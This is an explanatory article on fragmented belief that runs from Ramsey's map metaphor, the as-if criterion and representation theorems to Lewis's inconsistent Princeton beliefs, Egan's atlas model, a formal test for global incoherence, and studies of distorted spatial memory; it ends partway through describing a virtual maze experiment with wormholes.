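# Fragmented belief: when what an agent does fits no single coherent model of the world

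## How a picture of the world is inferred from behaviour

Philosophers call an agent's beliefs fragmented when each part of what it does fits some consistent picture of the world, but no single consistent picture fits all of it. The idea comes from the philosophy of mind and from decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires bear on choice. Researchers have since found a similar puzzle in neural networks that learn from street routes. The idea builds on the ordinary practice of working out what somebody believes from what they do.

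Suppose a resident gives directions to strangers in a town with a square street grid. She sends someone from the station to the library by going two blocks north and one block east, and someone from the library to the market by going three blocks west. A listener who heard both answers can work out that she would send someone from the station to the market by going two blocks north and two blocks west, even though nobody has asked her for that route. The listener now has a guess about how she thinks the town is laid out, and can also use it to predict her own walks, such as which way she would turn if roadworks closed her usual street.

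This inference depends on what she wants. If she enjoys sending tourists astray, the same words suggest that she thinks the library is somewhere else. Her directions depend on both her beliefs and her desires, so the listener has to guess at both, and normally starts by assuming that she means to help.

### Belief as a map

Philosophers still describe belief with an image from the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey (1903–1930). In a 1929 paper, he called a belief of the simplest sort "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) explains why he limited the image to simple beliefs. A belief about *all* things of some kind would need an infinite map, which Ramsey thought nobody could take in or steer by, so he treated general beliefs as rules for forming particular ones when the occasion arises. In this image,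 guiding action matters more than being written down or put into words. Ramsey was happy to say that a chicken believes a certain kind of caterpillar to be poisonous if bad experiences have taught it to avoid them.

In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey (1926) asked how to measure the strength of a belief. He rejected the intensity of a feeling of conviction as a measure because people have hardly any feeling about the things they take most for granted. He settled on how far a person would act on the belief in suitable circumstances. Those circumstances may never arise. A person can believe for years that the earth is round without the belief affecting what they do, just as arsenic is poisonous even if nobody ever eats it.

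His example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one of two roads is probably right, sets off along it, and then sees someone across the fields who would know. How far out of the way will the traveller go to ask? Write p for the traveller's degree of belief that the road is right, r for the value of arriving at the right place, w for the value of arriving at the wrong one, and f(x) for the trouble of going x yards to ask. Walking on without asking is worth pr + (1 − p)w on average. Asking guarantees the right destination, so it is worth r − f(x). Asking therefore pays whenever f(x) is less than (1 − p)(r − w). If d is the distance at which the traveller is only just willing to go, then

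p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w).

Suppose the right destination is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and each hundred yards walked to ask for directions subtracts 1. A traveller who would walk at most 300 yards to ask believes to degree 0.7 that the road is right, and one who would walk at most 50 yards believes it to degree 0.95. But an observer can calculate these degrees only by assuming how much the traveller values each destination and dislikes the walk. Without those assumptions, a refusal to cross a field to ask could come from confidence about the road or from a dislike of mud.

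Ramsey held that a degree of belief, like a time interval in Einstein's physics, has no precise meaning until someone specifies how to measure it. He thought that for many purposes one can assume the different ways of measuring it agree, though he noted that they agree only approximately.

Comparing an agent's picture of the world to a map also leaves open what sort of object a theorist should use to describe that picture. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, the philosopher Andy Egan mentions three standard choices, and the resident's town can illustrate each.

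- A **set of possible worlds**. A possible world is a complete way things could be, and the set contains every world the person has not ruled out. After the resident's two answers, her set includes worlds with all kinds of weather and all kinds of mayor, but in every one of them the market lies two blocks north and two blocks west of the station.
- A **credence function**, which assigns each proposition a degree of belief between 0 and 1 and obeys the laws of probability. If she is 0.9 confident that the market is west of the library, her credence that it is not must be 0.1. This version has room for doubt, which Ramsey's traveller needs.
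- A **consistent and closed set of propositions**. "Consistent" means that all its members could be true together, and "closed" means that it contains everything that follows from them. If both of her directions are in the set, so is the route from the station to the market, whether or not she has ever thought about it.

All three models represent the believer as better at logic than any real person, since people routinely miss consequences of what they believe. This objection is old and serious, but Egan deliberately sets it aside because he thinks the models have another fault that would remain even if this one were fixed.

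### World models and the as-if criterion

Researchers who study neural networks talk about "world models" where philosophers talk about maps, and they agree less than philosophers do about what the term requires. Designers adjust a network until it predicts well, without building in a map, and then wonder whether anything like one has formed inside.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires a world model to be an internal model of the environment's hidden state, of how that state produces observations, and of how actions change it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use a less demanding definition, in which the network's internal activity must contain a simplified state of the world that some simple function can read off, but the network need not be able to simulate what its actions would do. In their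 example, a robot vacuum cleaner's camera sends images to a network that drives the motors, and the network's internal activity represents where the robot is on a floor plan of the living room.

Both definitions concern what is inside an agent, while Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, study behaviour. They trained networks on Manhattan taxi rides and asked what street map the networks' output implied, much as the listener asks about the resident.

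A world model, in a sense broad enough to cover both the resident and the robot, is whatever in an agent represents how its surroundings are laid out and how they change, and guides what it does. Inferring a world model from behaviour requires a rule. The usual one, often left unstated, is the **as-if criterion**: an agent has a given world model if it acts as it would if that model were guiding it. "Acts" has to cover what the agent would do in situations that never come up, for the reason Ramsey gave about arsenic. The criterion also depends on the agent's desires, since in Egan's terms, to act like someone who believes P is to be disposed to do what would satisfy one's desires if P were true.

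One attraction of the criterion is that it lets a theorist explain what people do without knowing how their brains store information. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) consider a soldier who walks a winding path through a minefield and survives, and a bank manager who turns the dials of a safe in exactly the way that opens it. They explain both successes by the information available to the person. They treat credences similarly, so that a person can have credence 1/3 in rain tomorrow without having an inner sentence about rain with the number 1/3 attached. A theorist can also attribute the same information to creatures with completely different insides, such as the customers of an alien cantina in Elga and Rayo's example.

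Li and colleagues offer a counterexample to treating the as-if criterion as a definition. It would be easy to write a program that predicts every position in a game of tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. Its behaviour would be perfect, but they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. Anyone who treats the criterion as a definition must either disagree with them or add a condition about what goes on inside. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) make the related point that the behaviour of networks that learn street routes does not establish which mechanism produces it.

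Coping with many different situations works better as evidence that an agent has a model of the world than as a definition of having one. Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that a player could memorise a table of the right moves. But a table of directions between every two places in a town, for every combination of closed streets, would be far too big for a resident to memorise. If she can find a way around any closure a questioner thinks up, the best explanation is that she is using something like a map. The evidence is stronger when the tests are more varied, and a few familiar routes would show very little.

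### What a representation theorem promises

Economists and decision theorists make the inference from choices to beliefs exact by using expected utility. An action's expected utility is the average value (or "utility") of its outcomes across the possible states of the world, weighted by the probability of each state. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, gives the example of someone deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat. Life on the boat has utility 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, and staying at home has utility 100 either way. If the chance that the boat is seaworthy is one half, going has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is more than the 100 for staying home, so the person should go.

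An observer who knows the utilities can do this calculation in reverse to infer the person's opinion of the boat. Going and staying have equal expected utility when 200p + 20(1 − p) = 100, that is, when p = 4/9. Someone who maximizes expected utility and chooses the boat must therefore have a credence of at least 4/9 that it is seaworthy. One choice gives only a bound, but further choices, with better and worse alternatives to going, would narrow the range.

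This still assumes that the observer knows the person's utilities. Ramsey found a way to avoid that assumption. The observer first finds a proposition whose truth the person doesn't care about in itself, such as that a coin will land heads, and offers a choice between two gambles. One gives a good prize if the proposition is true and a poor one if it is false, and the other swaps the prizes. A person who prefers the good prize but doesn't mind which gamble they get must believe the proposition to degree one half. The observer can then use further gambles on that proposition to find out when the difference in value between two outcomes equals the difference between two others, which gives a scale of utility. With that scale, the observer can measure every other belief by the method used for the boat.

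A representation theorem gives conditions under which a procedure like this must succeed. The best-known one, published by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954, starts only from a person's preferences among actions, which must obey certain axioms. The person must be able to compare any two actions. Someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, must like A at least as much as C. Someone who would pick A over B on learning that an event will happen, and also on learning that it won't, must pick A without knowing either way. There are several more axioms, mostly technical. Savage proved that if the preferences meet all of these conditions, there is one credence function, and a scale of utility to go with it, such that the person always prefers the action with the higher expected utility. To an observer, the person's choices look exactly like those of someone who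 consults a single set of probabilities every time. Other theorems of this family do not always single out one credence function.

As Thoma points out, Savage relies on the strong assumption that people have preferences even about actions that could not exist, such as one that brings great happiness whether or not the apocalypse comes tomorrow.

The theorem also proves less than an observer would like to conclude from it. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, remark that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic without being one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences among actions unchanged. Savage's method would still attribute Holmes's old credences to him, though he no longer has them. The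 case is far-fetched, and one may doubt that a person's credences and desires could change that much without changing their preferences. But it shows that an observer needs psychology as well as the theorem to work out what a person really believes.

Some decision theorists avoid the gap by saying that credences and utilities are only a convenient way of writing preferences down. Thoma notes that, on this view, a person whose preferences break the axioms has no credences at all. It would be awkward to say this about the resident if one of her answers did not fit the others.

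### One map for everything

Ramsey's map, the three ways of describing it and Savage's theorem share the assumption that one body of beliefs guides everything the agent does at a given time. A **unified model of belief** explains all of an agent's belief-guided behaviour at a time by a single set of worlds, a single credence function or a single set of propositions. Egan describes the beliefs in such a model as "always on". If the resident's belief about where the library is explains what she tells strangers, the same belief must also guide her when she walks there herself and when she votes on a plan to move the bus stop.

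The assumption would be implausible without the qualifications "belief-guided" and "at a time". The first allows for behaviour that beliefs don't explain. Meacham and Weisberg observe that many people who know cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off the desk. A unified model can attribute this to fear rather than to a belief that cockroaches are dangerous. The second allows for changes in belief. A resident who hears that the library has moved will give new directions, and a unified model handles this by replacing the resident's old body of beliefs with a new one.

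Neither qualification helps with the following case. A third stranger stops the resident at the station and asks for the market. Her earlier answers put it two blocks north and two blocks west. She sends the stranger two blocks north and two blocks *east*. Nothing has happened to change her mind, and if the first two strangers came back she would tell them just what she told them before. She wants to help all three and is equally sure of herself each time. Any two of her answers fit some possible town, but no possible town fits all three. (The philosopher David Lewis reported a muddle of this sort in his own beliefs about a street and a railway line in Princeton.)

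A theorist with a unified model can pick a town that fits two of the answers and dismiss the third as a slip, or as not a product of belief. But the person gave all three answers in the same way, so nothing in how she gave them shows which one was the slip. This raises the question of what we should say someone believes when parts of her behaviour point to different maps.

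## Lewis's street and railway: one believer, two incompatible pictures

The best-known answer began with Lewis's own inconsistent beliefs about Princeton, New Jersey. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), he reported that he used to believe that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees.

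With a tolerance of 20 degrees, the three beliefs conflict in the same way as the resident's three answers. If the street lies within 20 degrees of east–west and the railway within 20 degrees of north–south, the angle between them is at least 90 − 20 − 20 = 50 degrees, far more than "roughly parallel" allows. With a tolerance of 30 degrees, the beliefs could all be true of a street that runs 60 degrees from north and a railway that runs 30 degrees from north.

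Lewis concluded that his system of beliefs had split into two overlapping fragments. In one, the street ran east–west and the railway ran parallel to it. In the other, the railway ran north–south and the street ran parallel to it. Different situations brought different fragments into action, so his beliefs appeared "now as one consistent corpus, now as another". Once he put the two fragments together, he came to think that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

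### Believing A and believing B without believing "A and B"

Lewis held that something is true according to a person's fragmented beliefs if it is true according to at least one fragment. He was also inclined to think that each fragment, on its own, contains everything that follows from its contents by ordinary logic.

By this rule, Lewis believed that the street ran east–west and believed that the railway ran north–south, but he did not believe their conjunction. The conjunction is consistent, since a street can cross a railway at right angles. He failed to believe it only because neither fragment contained both claims. For the same reason, he did not believe the impossible conjunction of all three claims.

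Under the rule, Lewis also had directly contradictory beliefs. If the street runs roughly east–west and the railway is roughly parallel to it, then the railway does not run roughly north–south. So Lewis believed both that the railway ran roughly north–south and that it did not. This looks disastrous because in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, a principle called *ex falso quodlibet* ("from a falsehood, anything"). Someone who believed a contradiction and everything that follows from it would believe every claim, including that the moon is made of cheese.

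The usual proof that a contradiction implies everything shows how Lewis avoids believing everything. The proof starts with "the railway runs north–south". It follows that either the railway runs north–south or the moon is cheese, because an "or" sentence is true whenever one of its halves is. Adding "the railway does not run north–south" rules out the first half, so the moon is cheese. The "or" sentence belongs to the fragment in which the railway runs north–south, and the denial belongs to the other fragment. The last step requires using both fragments at once, which Lewis never did. Only an inference from two or more premises can mix fragments, and when it does, its conclusion may belong to no fragment.

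Lewis worked this out to answer logicians who held that the premises of a valid argument must be relevant to its conclusion. They had begun to argue that irrelevant inferences such as *ex falso quodlibet* can lead from truth to error. For that they needed sentences that are both true and false, and one suggestion was to look at inconsistent bodies of information, such as a data bank, an encyclopedia or somebody's beliefs. Lewis agreed that a sentence and its negation can both be true according to such a body. But a counterexample to "A and not-A, therefore B" requires their *conjunction* to be true according to it as well, and in a fragmented body it need not be. He added that fragmentation also blocks the inference from two separate beliefs to their conjunction, where the premises are clearly relevant to the conclusion, so a lack of relevance cannot be what prevents everything from following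 from the contradiction.

Lewis did not insist that his rule was the only reasonable one. Another rule counts people as believing only what is true according to *every* fragment. Under that rule, Lewis believed that the street and the railway were parallel but had no belief about which way either ran, even though he would have told you a direction for each. A third rule pools the fragments and draws every consequence. Because the pooled fragments contradict each other, he would then believe everything, including the claim about the cheese. Lewis doubted that any useful rule could preserve everything a person explicitly holds, stop contradictions from spreading, and still keep the usual logic of "and".

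Ordinary speech gives some reason to doubt his choice. In *Mind & Language*, a teaching handout, Mandelkern (2026) points out that it sounds strange to say you think one friend will be at a party, and think another will be, but don't think they both will. But in a lottery with a million tickets, it seems fine to think of each ticket that it will lose without thinking that every ticket will.

The lottery also shows that failing to conjoin beliefs is not enough to establish fragmentation. A single credence function can give each ticket a 0.999999 chance of losing and still give no chance to their all losing. A single function can also fit Lewis's three beliefs, but only if his confidence in them is limited. At least one of the three is false in any possible town, so his credences in them cannot coherently add up to more than 2. He could coherently have a credence of 2/3 in each, by treating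 as equally likely the three cases in which exactly one is false, but he could not coherently be more confident than that in all three. Whether credences of 2/3 fit him depends on how he acts.

### Pointing north from the street and from the train

Lewis described his beliefs but said little about his behaviour. Egan fills it in. Asked which way is north, Lewis points at right angles to the street when he is on Nassau Street, and along the tracks when he is on the train. In both places he says that the street and the tracks are parallel, and he walks at right angles to them to get from one to the other. If both really run northeast–southwest, his two norths are 90 degrees apart, with true north halfway between them.

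Pointing alone does not rule out a single credence function. Someone with a credence of 2/3 in each belief would point in the same directions as a best guess. But by Ramsey's measure, with the values used earlier, he would walk about 330 yards out of his way to ask. If Lewis would not go even 50 yards to check any of the three, no coherent credence function describes him. The story needs this assumption, which is plausible because people are often quite sure of such things.

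One could respond by putting all three beliefs in a single body of beliefs and allowing it to be inconsistent, which would remove the need for fragments. Egan argues against this response.

1. Lewis's pointing and walking are deliberate, so a theory of belief should explain all of them by what he believes.
2. No single consistent body of beliefs explains all of them.
3. A single inconsistent body would guide everything he does. Lewis would therefore act, everywhere and all the time, like someone who thinks that Princeton is laid out in a geometrically impossible way.
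4. He does not act like that. On the street he acts like someone with one ordinary picture of the town, and on the train like someone with a different ordinary picture.
5. So allowing inconsistency does not help. The trouble comes from the assumption that there is a single body of beliefs.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Egan doubts that there is a clear answer to how a believer in an impossible Princeton would act, because it is hard to say what would satisfy anyone's desires if the railway both did and did not run north–south. So far as one can imagine such a person, he might give up at every corner, choose directions at random, or read up on exotic geometry before setting out for the station, but Lewis does none of these things.

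Defenders of a single body of belief can make it more precise by describing a person's beliefs with a set that includes *impossible* worlds, in which some contradictions are true. Lewis and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker both refused to admit such worlds, but Egan's argument does not depend on excluding them. An impossible world could be little more than a list of claims, without the consequences that would follow from them. Lewis's list has three entries. On the street he uses the entry about the street and points across it, and on the train he uses the entry about the railway and points along it. A single inconsistent body of belief therefore seems to explain what he does in both places.

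But the same list also gives the opposite answer. If the railway runs north–south and the street is parallel to it, then north lies along the street. The defender has to explain why Lewis never uses those two entries when he is standing on the street. If they don't come to mind there, then different beliefs guide him in different places, which is what the defender wanted to deny. A better reply is that people reason in as few steps as they can, and the entry about the street gives an answer in one step. That would explain where Lewis points, but only the rule about which entries he uses would be needed to predict it, and the impossible worlds would add nothing.

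The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, has a different objection to impossible worlds. Suppose he makes a chess move that allows his opponent to checkmate him in two moves. An explanation using impossible worlds would say he had some credence in an impossible situation where the move was safe, either because the opponent's bishop couldn't move or because its move was no threat. Neither is plausible, because he knew how the bishop moves and would have recognised each threat if someone had pointed it out. Schwarz concludes that he had the information but failed to access it.

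### An atlas in place of a map

Egan's remedy borrows an image from the philosopher Seth Yalcin, who in 2018 proposed replacing Ramsey's map with an *atlas*, from which we select the maps we steer by. A unified model describes a person by a set of possible worlds, and the fragmented model uses a set of such sets, one for each fragment. Lewis's atlas has two pages, one containing only worlds in which the street and the railway both run east–west, and the other only worlds in which they both run north–south. Each page can be consistent even though the two disagree. The street and the railway are parallel on both pages, so his belief that they are parallel guides him all the time, while his belief that the street runs east–west guides him only some of the time. A theorist who prefers credence functions can use a set of those instead.

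We can't predict what Lewis will do from the pages alone. A twin could have the same atlas but use it the other way round, pointing along the street when he is on the street and across the tracks when he is on the train. His total belief state must differ from Lewis's, since he would act differently in the same places. A total belief state must therefore include which actions each page guides, and Elga and Rayo record this in access tables.

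In Yalcin's version, the pages go with questions, and they can differ in how finely they divide the possibilities. Mandelkern illustrates this with an absent-minded detective from Stalnaker's book *Inquiry* (1984), who believes that the butler did it and has completely overlooked the chauffeur. Whether he believes that the chauffeur didn't do it depends on the question. If the question is whether it was the butler or not, he has an answer, and it rules out the chauffeur. If the question is whether it was the butler, the chauffeur or neither, he may have no settled view, and hearing the question might make him less confident that it was the butler. The detective has a coarse map that serves him well until someone asks about a detail it leaves out, but he has not contradicted himself.

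### When knowledge fails to turn up

Forgetfulness is a more common reason than contradiction for wanting an atlas. Egan describes Lucille, who knows the film *The Sound of Music*. When asked what the youngest von Trapp child was called, she hesitates and says that she doesn't know, but when asked whether the youngest was called Gretl, she says yes, of course. Both answers require the same piece of information. If she had a high credence that the name was Gretl before anyone asked, her "I don't know" is hard to explain, and if she had a low one, her "yes" is hard to explain.

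A question is poor evidence that its answer is yes, so the second question probably didn't teach her the answer. If someone had asked whether the youngest was called Brunhilde, she would presumably have said no. Limits on how many steps people can reason through don't explain her hesitation either, because she has nothing to work out. A better defence of the unified model is that she believed all along that it was Gretl but couldn't produce the word. This will appeal to anyone who has had a name on the tip of their tongue. It treats her hesitation as a failure of speech, outside the scope of a theory of belief.

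Egan's next example is harder to explain away because it involves a deliberate action. A friend from graduate school was watching a film on television during a thunderstorm when the house lost power. The friend decided to check email instead, went upstairs, and flipped the switch on the computer. Nothing happened, and the friend slapped their forehead. Going upstairs makes sense only for someone who expects the computer to work. But someone who had never known that computers need electricity would have been puzzled by the dead screen, not embarrassed.

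The friend seems to have known throughout that the computer needed power, but to have failed to use that knowledge in deciding what to do. If someone on the stairs had asked whether the computer needed power, the friend would have said "obviously", so it would be odd to say that the friend had forgotten this and then remembered it.

This is much like the failure to conjoin that Lewis describes. The news that the house had no power reached the fragment of the friend's mind that dealt with the television, but the fact that a computer is useless without power was in a different fragment. Anyone who put the two together would have stayed on the sofa. Egan suggests that people typically learn this way, with new information changing some fragments and leaving others as they were.

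### Two fragments at once

A unified model could still fit Lewis. Such models allow people to change their minds, so perhaps he has one complete set of beliefs on the street and swaps it for another when he boards the train. That would be odd, since boarding a train is no evidence about which way Nassau Street runs. But people do change their beliefs for bad reasons, and an observer who sees only one action at a time might find it hard to rule this out.

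Stalnaker's 1991 example of a chess player makes this defence much harder. The player is shrewd at the board but hopeless at explaining what he does there. In Egan's version, Ron plays expert chess in a common room while giving sincere but terrible advice to classmates at the other boards. He seems to have rich and accurate beliefs about strategy when judged by his moves, and bad ones when judged by his advice. Because he plays and advises at once, he has no time to change his mind in between.

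Ron's case also shows that knowing where and when a person acts does not always tell an observer which fragment is guiding the action. For Lewis's two fragments, the labels "on the street" and "on the train" are enough. The labels for Ron's fragments need to mention the *kind* of behaviour, because one fragment guides his own moves and the other guides what he tells people, even when he does both in the same chair within the same minute.

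A defender of the unified model has to discount either Ron's play or his advice as evidence of what he believes, and both seem hard to dismiss. The defender could say that Ron's play is a skill, like riding a bicycle, and that only his advice expresses his beliefs. This is more convincing for an opening he has played a hundred times than for a position he has never seen. In a new position he has to respond to his opponent's threats and to what might happen next, and it is hard to describe how he does that without mentioning what he thinks the threats are. The defender could instead discount the advice, but Ron means it, and sincere assertion is one of the best signs of belief.

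### What Stalnaker wanted from fragments

Stalnaker was interested in a problem about logic that philosophers call **logical omniscience**. He tied belief to action in much the way the as-if criterion does, and this led him to describe beliefs by sets of possible worlds. A truth of logic or mathematics holds in every possible world, so on this description every believer believes all such truths, including theorems that nobody has yet proved. Someone who believes P, and believes that if P then Q, also automatically believes Q.

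As Bozdag explains in a Munich doctoral thesis, Stalnaker thought the problem came partly from the assumption that one total set of possible worlds serves for every believer. A man and his dog may both believe that a bone is buried in the back yard. The man can wonder whether the bone is fake, but the dog has no concept of a fake bone, so the worlds that describe the dog's beliefs need not distinguish real bones from fake ones. Bozdag objects that this only moves the problem, because even after a theorist has settled which distinctions a believer can draw, two sentences that are true in all the same worlds still express the same belief.

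Fragments can explain how a person believes P and "if P then Q" without believing Q, since the two beliefs may be in different fragments. They can also explain what a person gains from deduction. Schwarz describes explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 whenever its digits add up to a multiple of 3. A two-digit number with digits a and b is 10a + b, which equals 9a + (a + b), and 9a is always divisible by 3. She already knew each of the facts he used, yet she learned something. On the fragmented account, she gained the ability to use those facts together.

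Fragmentation helps only to a point, because if each fragment obeys ordinary logic, it contains every truth of logic, however long and obscure, and adding more fragments doesn't change that. Some apparent ignorance of such truths may really be ignorance about words. In one of Schwarz's examples, a person who doesn't know what "dodecahedron" means may say they don't know whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces. But this doesn't explain the case of his daughter, who understood all the words. Relating beliefs to questions, as Yalcin does, avoids some of the difficulties, but Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal argue in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief* that it runs into similar ones.

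Schwarz thinks fragmentation is on the right track but too crude. A person can often combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but fail when there are seven or eight. Schwarz knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo address part of the problem with a decision theory that gives each kind of choice its own credence function. They assume that neighbouring functions are coherent enough for successive batches of "obvious" logical information to become available as a person's attention shifts.

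## When no single picture can fit: an exact test, and how people fare on it

An observer can define exactly what is wrong with Lewis's beliefs about Princeton, and with the resident's directions to the market, without guessing at what happens in anyone's head. The observer first sorts the agent's behaviour by context, which might be a place, a question, or a pair of questions that somebody asks together. The observer then picks a kind of model, such as flat street maps or credence functions. Relative to that kind of model, behaviour is **globally incoherent** if

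- in each context, some model of that kind agrees with what the agent does there, but
- no single model of that kind agrees with what the agent does in every context.

The resident's three answers meet both conditions. Someone who said in a single answer that the library was both east and west of the station would fail the first condition, because no map fits that answer. The definition describes behaviour without specifying its cause, and fragments are one possible cause.

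Ordinary error and uncertainty can both look like global incoherence. A resident who thinks the market is four blocks west of the library, when it is three, will send people one block too far west, wherever they start. Her directions all agree with each other because they come from one wrong map. A newcomer who can't remember whether the chemist is on Mill Street or Bridge Street might send one stranger to Mill Street and the next to Bridge Street. Both answers fit a single credence function that gives each street a probability of one half.

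People also change their minds. A resident who hears that the library has moved will give the new location when asked again. Random slips usually don't repeat. A taxi driver who says "left" for "right" once in fifty directions will usually get the same direction right the next time. A shopkeeper who sends his rival's customers the wrong way is pretending. His directions fit no single map, but his beliefs do, which anyone could check by watching him walk to the rival's shop.

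So to establish global incoherence, the observer has to return to the same contexts, get the same answers again, and have some idea of what the agent wants.

### Three legs that do not close

Flat maps have an exact test that needs only addition. Suppose a courier says the bakery is 3 blocks east of the depot, the chapel is 4 blocks north of the bakery, and the depot is 3 blocks west and 2 blocks south of the chapel.

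A flat map gives each place a position, written as a pair of numbers for blocks east and blocks north. The leg from one place to another is the position of the second minus the position of the first. Write D, B and C for the positions of the depot, bakery and chapel. Going round the loop adds each position once and subtracts it once, so the legs must cancel:

(B − D) + (C − B) + (D − C) = 0.

The courier's legs don't cancel:

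(3, 0) + (0, 4) + (−3, −2) = (0, 2).

Anyone who followed his directions would finish two blocks north of where they started. Yet any two of the legs fit a consistent map, but his directions for the remaining leg don't match that map.

| Legs the map keeps | What the map implies for the remaining leg | What the courier reports |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to bakery, bakery to chapel | Chapel to depot: 3 west, 4 south | 3 west, 2 south |
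| Bakery to chapel, chapel to depot | Depot to bakery: 3 east, 2 south | 3 east |
| Chapel to depot, depot to bakery | Bakery to chapel: 2 north | 4 north |

An observer can't tell from the three reports which one is wrong. Rounding doesn't explain the two-block gap. If the courier rounds to the nearest block, each leg can be off by at most half a block to the north or south, so all three together can be off by at most a block and a half.

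The same test works for any number of places, provided that walking a leg backwards counts as the same distance in the opposite direction. A set of reported legs fits a flat map exactly when every closed loop adds up to zero. In that case, a map-maker can put the depot anywhere and find each other place by adding up the legs along some route to it. Any two routes to a place give the same position, because going out by one and back by the other is a closed loop. Two legs of the courier's triangle always fit because there is no loop until he reports the third.

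### Three answers that cannot all differ

An observer who has only the frequencies of an agent's answers needs a different calculation. Take a street that runs east–west, with a bank, an inn and a school on it. For each building there is a yes-or-no question: is it on the north side? A questioner asks about two buildings at a time, over and over, and never about all three together. In every pair the two answers differ 80% of the time. (Say 40% yes–no, 40% no–yes, 10% yes–yes and 10% no–no.)

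Each pair is unremarkable on its own. The pairs are also consistent where they overlap, since each building gets a "yes" half the time, whichever other building the questioner asks about. But no single **joint distribution**, which would assign a probability to each of the eight possible sets of three answers, produces all three rates.

1. In two of the eight sets, all three answers are the same, so no pair differs.
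2. In the other six, one building is across the street from the other two, so exactly two pairs differ.
3. All three pairs can never differ at once, because a street has only two sides.
4. So the average number of differing pairs is at most 2, however the probabilities are spread over the eight sets.
5. That average is the sum of the three rates. Here the sum is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4.

If the three rates are equal, none can be higher than two-thirds. The same limit applied to Lewis's credences in his three beliefs, for the same reason.

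The questioner needs enough data to rule out chance. Suppose the answers come from a joint distribution in which each pair differs two-thirds of the time. With ten askings per pair, the overall rate would reach 80% or more by chance about one time in twelve. With a hundred askings per pair, it would do so less than once in a hundred thousand times.

Mathematicians call the general question the **marginal problem**. Given probability distributions for overlapping groups of variables, is there one joint distribution for all the variables that agrees with each of them? In 1962 Nikolai Vorob'ev worked out which patterns of overlap guarantee that there is, provided the groups agree where they overlap. A chain is one such pattern, so if the questioner never pairs the bank with the school, a joint distribution always exists. One can build it by drawing answers for the bank and the inn from their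 table, then drawing the school's answer at the rate the inn-and-school table gives for that inn answer. Pairing the bank with the school closes the chain into a loop, as the courier's third leg did, and a joint distribution is no longer guaranteed.

Physicists encountered this problem in quantum mechanics, where an experimenter can measure certain quantities in pairs but not all at once. Arthur Fine showed in 1982 that, in the standard experiment, John Bell's inequalities hold exactly when a joint distribution exists for all the quantities. Samson Abramsky and Adam Brandenburger gave a general treatment in 2011 that also covers cases where we know only which combinations of answers are possible, not how often each occurs.

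When no joint distribution exists, the agent cannot be producing its answers by drawing a ready-made set of three at random and reporting the two the questioner asks for, unless the choice of pair affects the draw.

### Streets remembered as a grid

People misremember real streets in predictable ways. Moar, Hamer and Woods (1983) proposed in *The Role of Grid Schemata in Memory for Large-scale Environments* that we remember a town as a grid and distort its features to fit. They predicted that people would remember crooked junctions as right angles, streets running in roughly the same direction as parallel, and bent streets as straight. They made two similar predictions about how buildings line up with streets and with each other. Students at Bucknell University drew maps of the campus from memory, and the maps showed all five distortions. In another experiment, students asked to pick the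 most accurate of nine small maps of a single feature tended to choose ones distorted in the predicted way.

Final-year students, who were more familiar with the area, drew significantly more buildings, streets and names than first-year students did, but the researchers found no significant difference in how far the two groups' maps were distorted towards a grid.

A habit like this may have led Lewis to his inconsistent beliefs, if he rounded the street to one axis of a grid and the railway to the other while remembering correctly that they were parallel. The Bucknell drawings themselves are evidence of plain error rather than global incoherence, because any drawing on paper is a flat map, however inaccurate.

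Separate judgements of angles come closer to a test, since they don't have to fit together on one sheet. In his review *Non Euclidean navigation* (2019), the psychologist William Warren cites several studies, including one by Moar and Bower in 1983, in which people remembered junctions as closer to 90 degrees than they were. When 30 residents of Cambridge drew junctions whose true angles were 60–70 or 110–120 degrees, nearly all their drawings came out close to 90.

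If three streets form a triangle on a flat map, the corners add up to 180 degrees. Someone who remembers every corner as roughly a right angle remembers a total of about 270. A flat town could have any two of those corners if its streets were laid out differently, but it couldn't have all three. The courier's legs failed to close in the same way.

Judgements of distance raise similar doubts. Any measure of distance has to obey certain rules. A place is at zero distance only from itself, the distance between two places is the same in both directions, and going by way of a third place is never shorter than going direct. Yet people tend to judge the distance from a landmark to an ordinary building as shorter than the distance back. Some psychologists attribute this to the way people retrieve memories, in which case the stored distances may still be consistent.

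Warren's review also explains why results like these had not settled what people store. When people point to places they know, they are typically off by 20 to 100 degrees. With errors that large, almost any set of judgements could come from a flat map that is blurred or distorted, and supporters of flat maps had never said how much inconsistency would refute their view.

### A maze with wormholes

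Warren, Rothman and colleagues (2017), in *Wormholes in virtual space*, therefore studied what people learn from a world that isn't flat, rather than how accurately they learn a flat one. Participants wore a headset that showed them a hedge maze as they walked around a 12-metre-square room. The maze had a home position with direct paths to eight objects, such as a cactus and a bookcase. For about half the participants, it also had two "wormholes", each an invisible portal across a corridor. When someone stepped through one, they kept walking normally in the real room, but the computer turned the maze 90 degrees around them and moved them 6 or 10 metres within it. The views on both sides matched, so they saw no jump.

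The paths from home to the cactus and the bookcase were about 90 degrees apart. Someone who reached the bookcase, turned 90 degrees and walked a short way through a wormhole would come to the cactus again, but 6 metres from where it had been in the room when they reached it from home.

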